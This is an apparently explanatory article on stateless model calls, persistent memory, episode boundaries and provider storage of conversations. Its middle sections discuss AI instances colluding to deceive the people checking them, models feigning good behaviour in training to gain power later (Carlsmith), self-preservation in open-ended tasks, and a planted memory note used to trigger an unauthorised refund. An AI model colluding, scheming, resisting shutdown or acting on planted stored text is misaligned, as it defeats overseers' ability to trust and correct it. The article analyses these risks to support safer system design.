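# Stateless calls and persistent memory in deployed AI models

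## What a stateless model call is

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text as output. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send a request over the internet and receive a reply. One request and its reply make up a call. In the basic form of the service, each call is stateless, meaning the model uses only its fixed weights and the text sent with the request, and nothing from earlier requests.

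Early services worked only in this way. Providers have since added stored conversations, memory and sessions, all built on the plain call. With stored conversations, the provider keeps the record of a conversation and feeds it back to the model. Memory is information saved in one conversation or task and supplied in a later one. Sessions are continuous runs on one task that can last for days and contain thousands of calls. Anyone who builds such a system, or judges whether its work still stays within one task and one stretch of time, needs to know what the plain call does.

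### From text to reply

An application first assembles the input from the developer's instructions, the user's message and perhaps a document. The service splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* includes a request whose only message is "Hello, Claude", which comes to 12 input tokens. That is more than the words alone would need, presumably because the service adds markers that show where a message starts and who wrote it.

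The model then uses these tokens and its weights, the numbers set in training, to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate decoding rule picks one token from that distribution, either the likeliest or a random draw (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and the model computes again, until it produces a token that ends the reply or hits a length limit. The service returns the text with a count of tokens, and the call ends with the weights unchanged. In Anthropic's example, the reply is "Hello!", which counts as 6 tokens.

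Everything in a call has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. OpenAI counts the input, the reply and any reasoning generated before the reply towards this limit. GPT-4o, one of its older models, has a window of 128,000 tokens and can write at most 16,384 tokens of output. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) estimates that an academic paper takes up roughly 10,000 tokens. At that length, the text of thirty papers alone would overflow the 200,000-token window that it gives as usual for models in March 2026.

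In their graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write a model call as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. This notation doesn't show that the answer is sampled at random. Perrier and Bennett (2025) stress in *Position*, a paper on why language-model agents are not normal agents, that the same query can yield different outputs. This can mislead anyone testing whether a system remembers, since two identical calls may give different answers even though the first had no influence on the second.

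### Two calls

OpenAI's guide to conversation state uses two example requests, "Tell me a joke." and "Explain why this is funny." If a developer sends them as separate calls and adds nothing, the input of the second call is only the five words of the second request. It doesn't include the joke, which was the output of the first call, and producing the joke didn't change the model's weights. The model will still reply, perhaps with a question about which joke the user means or with an explanation of a joke it makes up, but neither reply depends on the first call.

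Now the developer pastes the first exchange into the second call. The input contains the request for a joke, the joke, and the request to explain it, in that order, so the model can explain the joke. The weights and the service are the same as before, and only the input text has changed.

In Anthropic's example of the same procedure, the first call has 12 input tokens. The second has 30 and contains the greeting, the model's "Hello!" and a new question, "Can you describe LLMs to me?" The model processes the earlier exchange again as ordinary input.

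The "Hello!" in that second request may not have come from the model. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier replies themselves, and does so in its own example. A developer could replace the joke with a different one before sending it back, and the model would explain the replacement, because it has no record of its own to check against the transcript (the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in a conversation). The model also has no record of anything the developer leaves out. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI advises developers who make stateless requests to send back every item of the previous output, including reasoning items, which arrive encrypted. A developer who sends back only the visible answer omits the reasoning behind it.

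Waites describes how a chatbot's client library, the code that calls the provider, keeps the conversation history and sends it with every message, while the user sees only their message and the reply. Nothing runs between calls. If the user returns after two hours, the model has no sign of the gap unless the application sends the current time with the next message.

### What remembering amounts to

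*LiveMem* (2026), a paper on models that run for a long time, gives a formula for the output of a standard attention-based model with fixed weights. With the time index dropped, it is y ~ p_θ(y | C), which means that the output y is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the weights θ and the contents C of the context window. The formula has no term for earlier calls. Once a passage has left C, it can affect the output only if some system outside the model retrieves and uses either the passage or something derived from it, such as a summary or a piece of saved computation. In the second case, the original words may be gone.

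A provider can reuse a model's computation across calls without giving the model memory of earlier calls. While a model processes its input, it computes intermediate values for every token, called keys and values. The provider can cache these so that a later request with the same opening text skips that work. *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* (2026) reports that values saved and restored in this way gave bit-identical logits, the raw scores from which the model's probabilities are computed, and that the method worked on all 30 models tested. On seven datasets, 98.7% of the prompt tokens came from storage. The paper calls this a shift from stateless to stateful inference, which is a fair description of the computation required. But the restored values stand in for a particular piece of text, and the model would produce the same scores by processing that text again. So far the evidence comes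 from the method's developers, who list results from independent operators among the next steps.

Writers disagree about whether to describe the model as having a memory. Van Duijn and colleagues title their discussion "LLMs are Memory-less Functions", while Waites holds that the model is not a memoryless process and has a small memory, the context window. Both descriptions fit the same facts. The context window serves as memory during a call, and something has to fill it again for the next one. Van Duijn and colleagues assign that job to the harness, the code around the model that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. They define an agent as a model plus a harness.

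Leaving the model itself stateless also has a practical advantage. Perrier and Bennett point out that the same model can handle very different queries because earlier context doesn't constrain it. But they also note that any apparent persistence then depends on how someone curates, summarises or appends the earlier output. If that history is incomplete or altered, an earlier decision may be lost or reversed.

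### Three things that "stateless" can describe

"Stateless" can describe the model's computation, the application built around the model, or the provider's record-keeping. A system can be stateless in one of these respects and not in the others.

Lin uses "stateless" to mean only that a model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. By this definition, a chatbot that can recall last month's conversation still runs on a stateless model. Perrier and Bennett likewise call a model stateless if it receives its history as added context.

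Applications vary much more in how much state they keep. One that sorts incoming email with a single call per message, then discards the message and the answer, holds no state. A chat application may make the same kind of call and keep every transcript in a database. Lin describes two opposite errors about such products. Some people believe a chat assistant learns from everything they tell it, and others believe it produces each reply in isolation. Developers who make the second error design systems that assume no state, even though the product around the model keeps plenty.

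The job of storing a conversation's history can move from the application to the API provider without any change in the model. *Messages examples*, an older version of Anthropic's guide, describes the API as stateless, so developers "always send the full conversational history". The newer guide describes it as stateless "by default", because a trial feature can now hold a conversation for a few minutes between requests. OpenAI offers a similar feature with longer storage, and it bills all the earlier input tokens in the conversation as input with each new request. The earlier text therefore still counts as part of each request, although the developer no longer sends it.

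A provider may keep records of a call even if the model carries nothing over to the next one and the developer's program stores nothing. OpenAI distinguishes application state, the data a feature needs to work, from abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps to enforce its usage policies and which may contain prompts and replies. Its older chat endpoint (the address to which software sends a request) keeps no application state by default, with a few exceptions such as audio, but OpenAI still logs the calls and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Its newer Responses endpoint also saves each response for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

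OpenAI lets approved customers choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the monitoring logs and forces the storage setting off. Stored conversations are not eligible and remain until someone deletes them. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for review and reporting. The setting also does not affect the customer's own database, where the application may store the full conversation.

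A log does not affect later model calls until somebody uses it. An application can copy it into the input of a later call, or a provider can train a new model on it. OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. This rules out the second route for customers who have not opted in, as long as the policy holds.

### Where state can live

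Lin suggests asking where a product stores information, how it reuses it and under what policy, instead of whether the model remembers. Lin distinguishes three layers: the weights, the context, and the product's external stores. For a system that acts as well as answers, it helps to separate the provider's store from the files and tools the system can use, and to add the outside world as another layer.

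| Place | What it holds | Route into a later call |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A lossy compression of the training data | Present in every call, unchanged until the provider trains or replaces the model |
| Context window | The input of the current call and the reply so far | None, unless something copies the text into the next input |
| Provider's store | Stored conversations, saved responses, uploaded files, logs, caches | The service loads it, usually by reference to an identifier |
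| Files and tools | Notes, databases, user profiles, credentials, schedules | The application inserts it, or the model fetches it with a tool |
| Outside world | Sent emails, placed orders, published code, what people now believe | A person or a tool reports the changed world to the model |

A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), treats weights, caches and external stores as forms of memory that differ mainly in how long they last and how the model accesses them. It counts a document store or a tool's output as memory only if it enters the generation process and has a reproducible influence on what the model generates. By that test, a file that sits unread on a disk is not memory, but it becomes memory when a tool opens it. An inventory of a system's state therefore has to include everything the system could read, not only what it usually reads.

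Persistent state is anything that outlasts a task and can affect a later one, wherever it is held. Unlike a transcript, which is easy to delete, a sent email can't be taken back. An agent that receives a reply to it a week later is dealing with the consequences of its earlier work, even if every file and log is gone.

### Episodes

An episode is one task from start to finish, after which someone resets the system. A system has episodic boundedness if each episode has a limited task, limited time and limited resources, and leaves nothing behind that shapes the next one. Carry-over is any effect of earlier episodes on what the system does in a later one.

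Stateless calls do not guarantee that nothing carries over between tasks. Suppose a software company has an agent fix one bug a day. On Monday the harness makes two hundred stateless calls, sends the growing transcript with each one, and deletes the transcript when the bug is fixed. That episode is long, but it can still be bounded. If the agent also leaves a file of notes in the company's code and Tuesday's agent reads it, Monday's work affects Tuesday's, even though no weights have changed and the provider may have kept nothing. Conversely, if the provider stores a conversation on its servers and deletes it when the task ends, nothing carries over by that route, even though the interface was stateful.

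In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building highly capable AI out of many services with bounded tasks. Part of his case for its safety was that "fixed (hence memory-free)" instances make "history-blind" decisions, which makes it harder for them to collude in deceiving people. Instances that carry information over from earlier episodes are no longer history-blind, so whether the argument applies to a deployed system depends on whether its episodes are bounded.

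## Deciding what a bounded episode is meant to guarantee

Drexler expects several benefits from bounded tasks besides resistance to collusion. He argues that a system whose aims end with its task has no use for self-preservation, and that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do one narrow job. Each benefit depends on a different property, so a system can lose one and keep the others. Whether a deployed system is still episodic therefore depends on what the episode boundary is meant to guarantee.

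Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier work on nanotechnology, proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals across the whole future. In his proposal, AI systems do bounded tasks, and even developing new systems is one of those tasks. In a 2018 talk, he described such systems as working "in bounded time with bounded resources". Some would still be agents, such as self-driving cars, which plan and make decisions, and he expects people to want many agents of that sort.

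### Aims that end with the task

Drexler's section on goals starts from two ideas in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals worth pursuing. A system with a long-term goal does better if it continues to exist, keeps its goals intact, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires resources. This is a large part of why some people fear advanced AI, since such a system might resist being switched off, whatever its purpose.

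Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence has a limited scope. If high intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with the goal of translating one sentence. Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence applies to agents whose final goals concern the future, and a translation system has no goal beyond translating its sentence. Protecting itself or collecting more computers would waste resources without improving the translation, so developers who optimise the system for its task would tend to remove such behaviour.

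A narrow goal isn't enough for this argument, because it can still leave effort unlimited. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery, and that goal concerns only a single game. The goal "Play a good game in ten minutes on this computer" limits the effort by setting the time and the hardware.

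Drexler claims that practical tasks are "readily or naturally bounded in scope and duration". He counts among them the work that keeps a service going, such as asking users what they want, monitoring quality and upgrading the software. He supports the claim with what he calls a brief sketch, and his critics mostly attack this part of his case. He also concedes that an economy of AI services would drift towards self-preservation and growth, as today's economy does, without any single system planning it.

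This argument does not depend on whether a system has memory. A translation system could keep a record of every sentence it ever translated and still aim only to translate the current one, while a model that keeps nothing between calls could, in principle, have an aim that reaches years ahead.

### Decisions without a history

The phrase "history-blind" comes from Drexler's section on collusion. He imagines people using several highly capable question-answering systems to check each other's answers, and considers the objection that the systems would cooperate to deceive their users. He argues that such cooperation is easier when the participants are few and similar, make repeated decisions, can observe each other's actions, and know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if the scheme can survive some of them dropping out.

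In his view, ordinary good engineering produces the opposite conditions. Developers use several competing systems and add critics because this improves the answers. They give each system only the information its problem requires, and they apply the same fixed, memory-free instance to many problems, so that each decision is a single move.

To see why single moves matter, suppose one model writes code, another reviews it, and the reviewer approves a flawed change on Monday. If both have records, the writer can return the favour on Tuesday, and either can stop cooperating when the other lets it down. Without records, neither can tell how the other behaved before, so there is nothing to repay or punish.

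Memory removes some obstacles to collusion, because agents that read and write the same notes have a shared history and can see what the others did. Having many participants, or critics with opposing objectives, would still make collusion harder.

A lack of memory isn't sufficient protection either. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they may make the same choice without exchanging a message. Drexler addresses an extreme version of this in a footnote, where isolated systems infer that others like themselves exist and collude with them unseen. He replies that such systems would also infer that critics and competitors unlike themselves exist, and would conclude that deception was risky. This reply only works if developers have included critics of a different kind, which a product that uses one model for every role doesn't have.

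### From one string to another

In his section on world knowledge, Drexler responds to a different worry, that a safe system has to be ignorant. A good translator needs to know some history, some chemistry and a lot about people's motives, and translation systems learn from huge general collections of text. Yet the task stays the same however much the system knows. Drexler describes it as a function of type string → string, which means the system takes in text, returns text in another language and does nothing else.

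Every stateless call fits that description, including the calls that drive an agent. The type rules out neither memory nor action, because the input string may contain a year of stored notes and the output string may be a command that the harness carries out. A translator's effects are limited because its output goes to a reader and because its developers trained it only to translate. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks if applied to unconstrained profit-making by autonomous corporations.

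### What Drexler lets a system store

A service that stores data from thousands of users is compatible with Drexler's model. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars. Each car records what happens on the road, the manufacturer trains better driving software on all the records, and every car receives the new version. With N cars, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car falls in the same proportion. The manufacturer can also test the new version before releasing it. Drexler thinks that cars that learned only from their own experience couldn't compete. He also lists "aggregating data across tasks" among the bounded tasks.

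The fleet's past influences its future, so this is carry-over. But the fleet's experience goes through development and testing before it reaches any car, and each version of the software then stays fixed. An agent that writes a note on Monday and reads it on Tuesday has changed its own input, usually with no test in between. Drexler's claim about history-blind decisions therefore holds for the cars within each software version but not for the agent.

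To show that a product no longer fits his model, a critic has to point to stored material that reaches a running instance or to an aim without limits. A database of old conversations is evidence of neither. The difference shrinks as updates become more frequent, and a system retrained every night on user data with little testing would be close to the agent with the notes.

### Will useful systems stay bounded?

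Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds one system that can do everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

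He argues that some tasks don't split into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he can't see how separate services would share that work. He also thinks that a system which allocates work among the others would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans, even if every other system ran in bounded episodes.

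Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. Their remaining disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer performs as well as a unified one, which is an empirical question whose answer may vary by task. Sessions that last for days show that long work can run on thousands of stateless calls, but they don't settle this question, because the limits on each call are a poor guide to the limits on the whole.

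Ngo also expects firms to remove people from decision-making. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice has no reason to stay, and the firm may end up with a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler replied in his talk that decision-makers won't want to give up their power, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough for systems to present options and people to choose. According to Ngo, Drexler does agree that a consolidated system with a goal like that would be dangerous.

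The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers beyond systems that only give answers, partly because waiting for a human slows decisions. If a human takes up half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed, so the firm has a strong reason to remove the human.

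He also argues that agents will give better answers than tools. The techniques that teach a system to choose actions can also teach it which data to learn from and how to use long-term memories or outside software. An agent can learn when acting doesn't help and refrain, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

Branwen's argument that people will build agents mostly challenges the limit on the translator, whose output goes to a reader. It is less of a challenge to Drexler's claim about aims, because an agent can have a bounded task. One reply to Branwen is that people will build agents, but most of their ability will probably come from training on large amounts of fixed data, so agents would be thin layers around models that only predict. Today's agents do look like this, but the reply applies only to the model, and the harness around it still takes actions.

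Demand has developed as Branwen expected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now give agents tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers, and agents are increasingly common across industries. This does not show that the agents have aims that persist after their tasks end.

Seth Herd, who has studied amnesia, argues for memory in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). He compares a stateless agent to a person who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn which errors keep coming up. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve with experience, makes the same comparison. It says current agents reason well within a task but keep nothing they could reuse when it ends. This description is a premise of the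 benchmark, so it supports Herd's view of the problem but doesn't show how much memory would help.

Herd also claims that memory can change a system's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want from it. For example, a model that has learned to be helpful and harmless towards people might store the conclusion that some AI systems count as people. Its weights and stated values would be the same, but it would now apply those values to those systems too, and might object to deleting one. Herd adds that most memories will have no such effect, but he doubts that anyone can neatly separate those that do from the ones that make an agent useful.

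He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. It included reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware, but he hadn't read the reports closely or tried to reproduce their findings. In 2025 he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. He proposed experiments in simulated text environments, which could be run before competent agents were available.

Drexler's car fleet offers a partial answer to Herd. If many firms use the same form, a provider can learn its common errors from all of them and release an improved model, so no instance needs a memory. This won't work for the name of a folder at one company, which is Herd's example of something worth remembering. A person could write the folder's name into the agent's instructions. That is still persistent state, but somebody chose it and can read it.

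Another argument is that reliable work will stay with stateless components. Companies build large online services from small programs that keep nothing between requests, because accumulated state causes failures that are hard to reproduce. On this view, nobody could adequately test a system that checks bridge designs or replaces car brakes if its behaviour drifted with experience. Each component should instead base its decision only on a file of instructions and a record of the current situation.

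The free text that language models write for later steps complicates this, because it is also state. One check is to have a different model continue from the same record. If performance drops, the record may contain something that only the first model can use.

Neither Herd nor the supporters of stateless components offer measurements of which design fails less often. They may not disagree much, since a system can remember a great deal while each of its components starts fresh. The stateless design keeps the memory in files that people can read and reset, which makes it easier to see what an episode has left behind.

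### Episodes in training and in deployment

Drexler's argument about self-preservation depends on the aims a system actually has, and a short job description doesn't determine those aims. They come from training, which has its own episodes. A training episode is usually a stretch of behaviour that ends with a reward, a score the training process uses to adjust the weights. It can differ in length from a deployment episode, and it can be longer than its designers think.

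*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about consequences. If a training run lasts from January to July, that period can't exceed six months, because no weight update has responded to anything later. It may still be much longer than one conversation.

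*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how the two can differ. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that it plays against its own past self. Its reward at each step is −1/2, plus 1 if it cooperated on the previous step, minus 1/2 if it cooperates now. Defecting raises the immediate reward by 1/2, while cooperating raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

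The researchers set the training to count only the current reward, so each step was meant to be its own episode. If that boundary holds, the agent learns to defect.

With a plain learning algorithm, it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. One reason is that this selection can favour learners whose earlier choices left them better off.

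Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any outer layer, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the rewards that have followed that action. Because the agent rarely changes its behaviour, cooperation mostly follows cooperation, which makes cooperating look better than it is for a single step.

The agent in this experiment has no memory and doesn't observe its previous choice. Its past affects it only through the reward. Clearing the transcript without resetting the environment would therefore not enforce the episode boundary.

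Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's choice go to another learner. This brought cooperation down to near the original level in most settings, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. Both environments were small and artificial, so the results are little guide to how often this happens in the training of large models. They do show that developers can't determine the incentivized episode just by looking at the reward they wrote.

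Even a correctly enforced training episode doesn't determine what a model will aim at. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to want coins in those ten minutes or coins over all time, and both aims may earn the same reward. The training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about the eleventh minute, but it may not remove such a concern either.

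Developers may also want a model to have long-term aims. If they reward it today for actions that look likely to raise profits over the next ten years, it may learn to pursue long-term profit even if every training episode is short.

Resetting a deployed model removes its records but leaves its weights unchanged. If the model has an aim that extends beyond the episode, every new instance has it too and can act on it without a message from an earlier one. Memory gives instances more means to pursue that aim, such as a plan, a list of what has already worked, or a credential. A model that behaved well in short training tasks may therefore need new tests before being deployed with memory.

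The two kinds of episode are no longer distinct if the provider keeps training on live use. Carlsmith assumes for most of his report that developers will do this, continually sampling users' interactions, scoring them and updating the weights. Conversations would then be training episodes, and the weights would carry information from one user's task to another's.

### Four questions for judging a system

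The guarantees give four questions to ask about a system, and each concerns the whole product, including its harness, tools and stores.

1. Is the task limited? Look for a point at which the work is finished, a cap on money and computing, and a fixed set of tools. "Fix this bug" passes and "improve our software" doesn't. Without such limits, Drexler's reason for expecting no drive towards acquiring resources is gone, because more resources would always help. With them, the reason holds only as far as training has given the model an aim that matches the job.

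2. Is the time limited? A job can be narrow and have no end. An agent with the task of keeping one server running fails if someone switches it off, so self-preservation pays and the other half of Drexler's argument about aims fails. It also matters whether a person or a program enforces the time limit, or whether the agent can extend it. A very long session is a doubtful case even if it does end. Carlsmith notes that a model with no aims beyond the episode can still feign good behaviour to gain power within it, especially if the episode is long.

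3. Does earlier work enter the input? This covers every place where state can live, including channels that nobody intended, since agents have shared state across runs that were supposed to be separate. If earlier work does enter, decisions are no longer history-blind, and Drexler's case against collusion has to rest on the number and diversity of the systems. A yes doesn't mean that behaviour has changed for the worse, which has to be measured, as in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that accumulate harmless memories.

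4. Can stored material authorise an action? This separates a system that merely remembers from one whose past can act. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe the usual safety check for an agent that resets. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls have authorisation, the agent is well behaved. The check works because the past is irrelevant, and it fails once stored material can license what the agent does next.

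The fourth question is easy to answer too generously, because stored text can gain authority without anyone granting it. Ding and colleagues mention a saved preference that silently fills in the details of a tool call, and a credential that still works long after the user meant it to lapse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes memory becoming "silently authoritative", so that a passing remark or mistake later counts as established knowledge.

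Suppose a customer-service agent stores the note "manager approved a £500 refund". If the agent uses the note only as a clue and asks the manager again, the permission still comes from the current task. If the harness treats the note as permission, anyone who can get such a note into the store can obtain a refund. This also removes the limit that made the translator safe, because text from an old task can now trigger a payment.

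Applied to some simple systems, the questions give these answers:

| System | Task limited? | Time limited? | Earlier work enters the input? | Stored material can authorise an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation service, one call per text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bug-fixing agent whose transcript is deleted after each bug | Yes | Yes | Only through the code it changed | No, if its permissions are set afresh each time |
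| The same agent with a notes file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it treats notes as instructions |
| Agent that keeps a server running | Narrow, but without an end | No | Yes, through logs and settings | Yes, if it reuses saved credentials |
| Personal assistant with memory and access to email | No | No | Yes | Yes, if saved preferences let it act without asking |

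## Carrying a conversation: resend it, chain it or store it

A user who asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "And its population?" expects the second answer to be about Paris. For that, the model needs the first exchange in its input, and developers can put it there in three ways, all of which OpenAI offers. The application can resend the whole transcript, pass on the identifier of the previous response, or attach a conversation object that the provider stores.

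### Three ways to continue

If the application resends the transcript, it has to keep its own copy. In the example in OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, this copy is a list, and the application adds the model's output and the next question to it before each new call. Because the application holds the list, it can shorten or edit it before any call.

The output it appends includes more than the visible answer. OpenAI's Responses endpoint returns a series of items, which can be messages, tool calls or reasoning. OpenAI lists dropping some of them as a common mistake. Each tool result, for example, has to include the identifier of the tool call it answers. Since February 2026, OpenAI has labelled the model's messages as interim commentary or the final answer. If GPT-5.5 treats an interim update as its final answer, OpenAI advises developers to check that their code preserves the label.

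To chain responses, the application sends the first question with storage switched on, and OpenAI returns the answer with an identifier. The second request contains only the new question and that identifier. OpenAI loads the stored exchange and supplies it to the model with the new question, so the application only has to keep track of the identifier. Every response has its own identifier, so a developer can also start two different continuations from the same point.

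When developers chain responses, any standing instructions they put in the separate instructions field of a request do not carry over to the next response, so they have to send them again each time. Suppose a shop's support assistant receives the instruction "never promise a refund" in that field with the first message only. From the second message on, the model sees the customer's earlier messages and its own replies but not the rule.

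The application creates a conversation object once, receives its identifier and attaches the identifier to each request. OpenAI puts the stored items ahead of the new input, and adds the new input and output to the object after the response completes. A contributor quotes the reference text for this procedure in *New*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the feature's launch. The identifier stays the same, and the application can use it across sessions, devices and jobs.

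The object's content changes with every turn, while a response identifier always points to the same response. The same contributor says developers can also delete messages from the object or insert items without running the model.

### From a single prompt to a stored conversation

OpenAI moved the transcript from the application to its own servers in stages. The years of the first three launches below come from VentureBeat, a technology news site, and the exact dates from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

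| Launched | Interface | Who keeps the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Completions | The application, as one piece of text |
| 2023 | Chat Completions | The application, as a list of messages |
| Late 2023 | Assistants API (beta) | OpenAI, in a thread |
| 11 March 2025 | Responses API | The application or OpenAI |
| 20 August 2025 | Conversations API | OpenAI, in a conversation object |
| 10 September 2026 | Agents API (public beta) | OpenAI, in a session |

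*Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) gives OpenAI's account of the changes. The Completions endpoint took a prompt and continued it. When OpenAI began training models to behave like conversational partners, it built Chat Completions in a weekend. The new endpoint let developers mark each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. With both endpoints, the application had to resend any earlier context the developer wanted the model to see.

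With the Assistants API, developers could store the transcript with OpenAI. An application added the user's message to a thread and started a "run", which applied a stored assistant (a model with its instructions and tools) to that thread. The application then checked repeatedly until the run finished. Coffey and Mital write that some developers liked this interface but that it was never widely adopted, because its design was limiting and harder to adopt than Chat Completions. The Responses API was meant to be as approachable as Chat Completions and as powerful as Assistants. Conversation objects later replaced threads, which could store only messages, not tool calls.

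On 26 August 2025 OpenAI gave developers a year's notice that it would close the Assistants API. OpenAI (2025) described assistants as an early idea of how to build agents, from before reasoning models, and said that the Responses API now had the same features. The Assistants API closed on 26 August 2026.

Developers who had relied on OpenAI to keep their records lost access to them. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the call that retrieved a thread's messages no longer works, and developers have to use whatever copies their applications kept. In a forum thread called *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, a developer reports trying two methods that OpenAI's documentation chatbot had suggested for saving stored instructions, neither of which worked.

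One of the two was to convert each assistant into a reusable prompt, which OpenAI also stores. But OpenAI plans to close reusable prompts as well, on 30 November 2026 according to its *Deprecations*, and advises developers to move the text into their application's code, so anyone who took this route has to migrate twice.

OpenAI still lists a rule that it keeps threads until the developer deletes them. If this rule covers the threads that remained in August 2026, OpenAI still has conversations that their owners can no longer read through the API.

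Anthropic's interface has stayed closer to Chat Completions, since the developer still resends the history by default. OpenAI has encouraged other providers to use its format, and in January 2026 it announced Open Responses, an open-source specification for interfaces that work with several providers' models. Providers that share a request format may still keep data for different lengths of time, so a developer who changes provider needs to check the storage terms again.

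### What OpenAI keeps

Developers can't assume that a saved response will be gone by OpenAI's 30-day limit, because OpenAI describes the period on its data page as "at least 30 days". In the launch thread, a contributor claimed that OpenAI kept responses forever, but gave no evidence.

OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about storage for Chat Completions. Its table of retention periods lists no stored state by default, but in the migration guide OpenAI says it stores chat completions by default for new accounts. A developer who wants no stored copy should therefore turn storage off in every request.

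The 30-day limit doesn't apply to conversation objects or to the items of any response that belongs to one. The abuse-monitoring copy also remains until someone deletes the conversation. Deletion may not be immediate. In ChatGPT, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account at once but allows up to 30 days to erase it from its systems, or longer if it has legal or security reasons to keep it.

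Switching storage off affects both chaining and conversation objects. Chaining relies on a stored response, so customers with Zero Data Retention can't use it. For conversation objects, the forum contributor found that a request with storage off still ran with the earlier messages, but OpenAI did not add the new turn to the object, so the next call would have no trace of it. This report dates from the launch, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

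An application that chains responses still needs its own transcript as a fallback. OpenAI keeps recent responses in memory while the connection stays open, so the next call can start faster. If OpenAI can't find a response by its identifier, it tells developers to start again without the identifier and send the full input.

### Reasoning that the application carries but can't read

OpenAI does not show developers a model's raw reasoning. Chat Completions drops that reasoning between calls, so the model starts each turn with the earlier messages but not the reasoning that produced them. Coffey and Mital compare this to a detective who forgets the clues every time they leave the room.

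The Responses API can preserve the reasoning whether or not storage is on. If it is on, OpenAI keeps the reasoning and reuses it when the application passes the previous response's identifier. If it is off, OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the application to send back with the next request. OpenAI then decrypts it in memory, uses it to generate the next response and discards it. OpenAI also encrypts and returns any new reasoning. In an earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Conversation state*, the example code explicitly requests the encrypted items, but OpenAI now includes them by default.

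Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a test of agents that use tools, through the Responses API than through Chat Completions. They attribute the whole difference to preserved reasoning. OpenAI's migration guide reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a coding test, in internal evaluations. Both figures come from OpenAI and concern GPT-5 or similar models, so they are weak evidence about the gain with current models. They also support preserving the reasoning, which encrypted items make possible without OpenAI storing the conversation.

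The model may not receive all the items an application returns. For models that support it, OpenAI has a separate setting that includes the available reasoning from all earlier turns in the next call. Without this setting, some returned items may have no effect on the reply.

OpenAI says it hides the raw reasoning because it may contain errors, or harmful content that the model would leave out of its final answer, and because showing it would help competitors. Coffey and Mital also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that hidden reasoning could help monitor a model for signs of manipulation. This only works if OpenAI doesn't train the reasoning to look acceptable, so it doesn't want users to see the reasoning.

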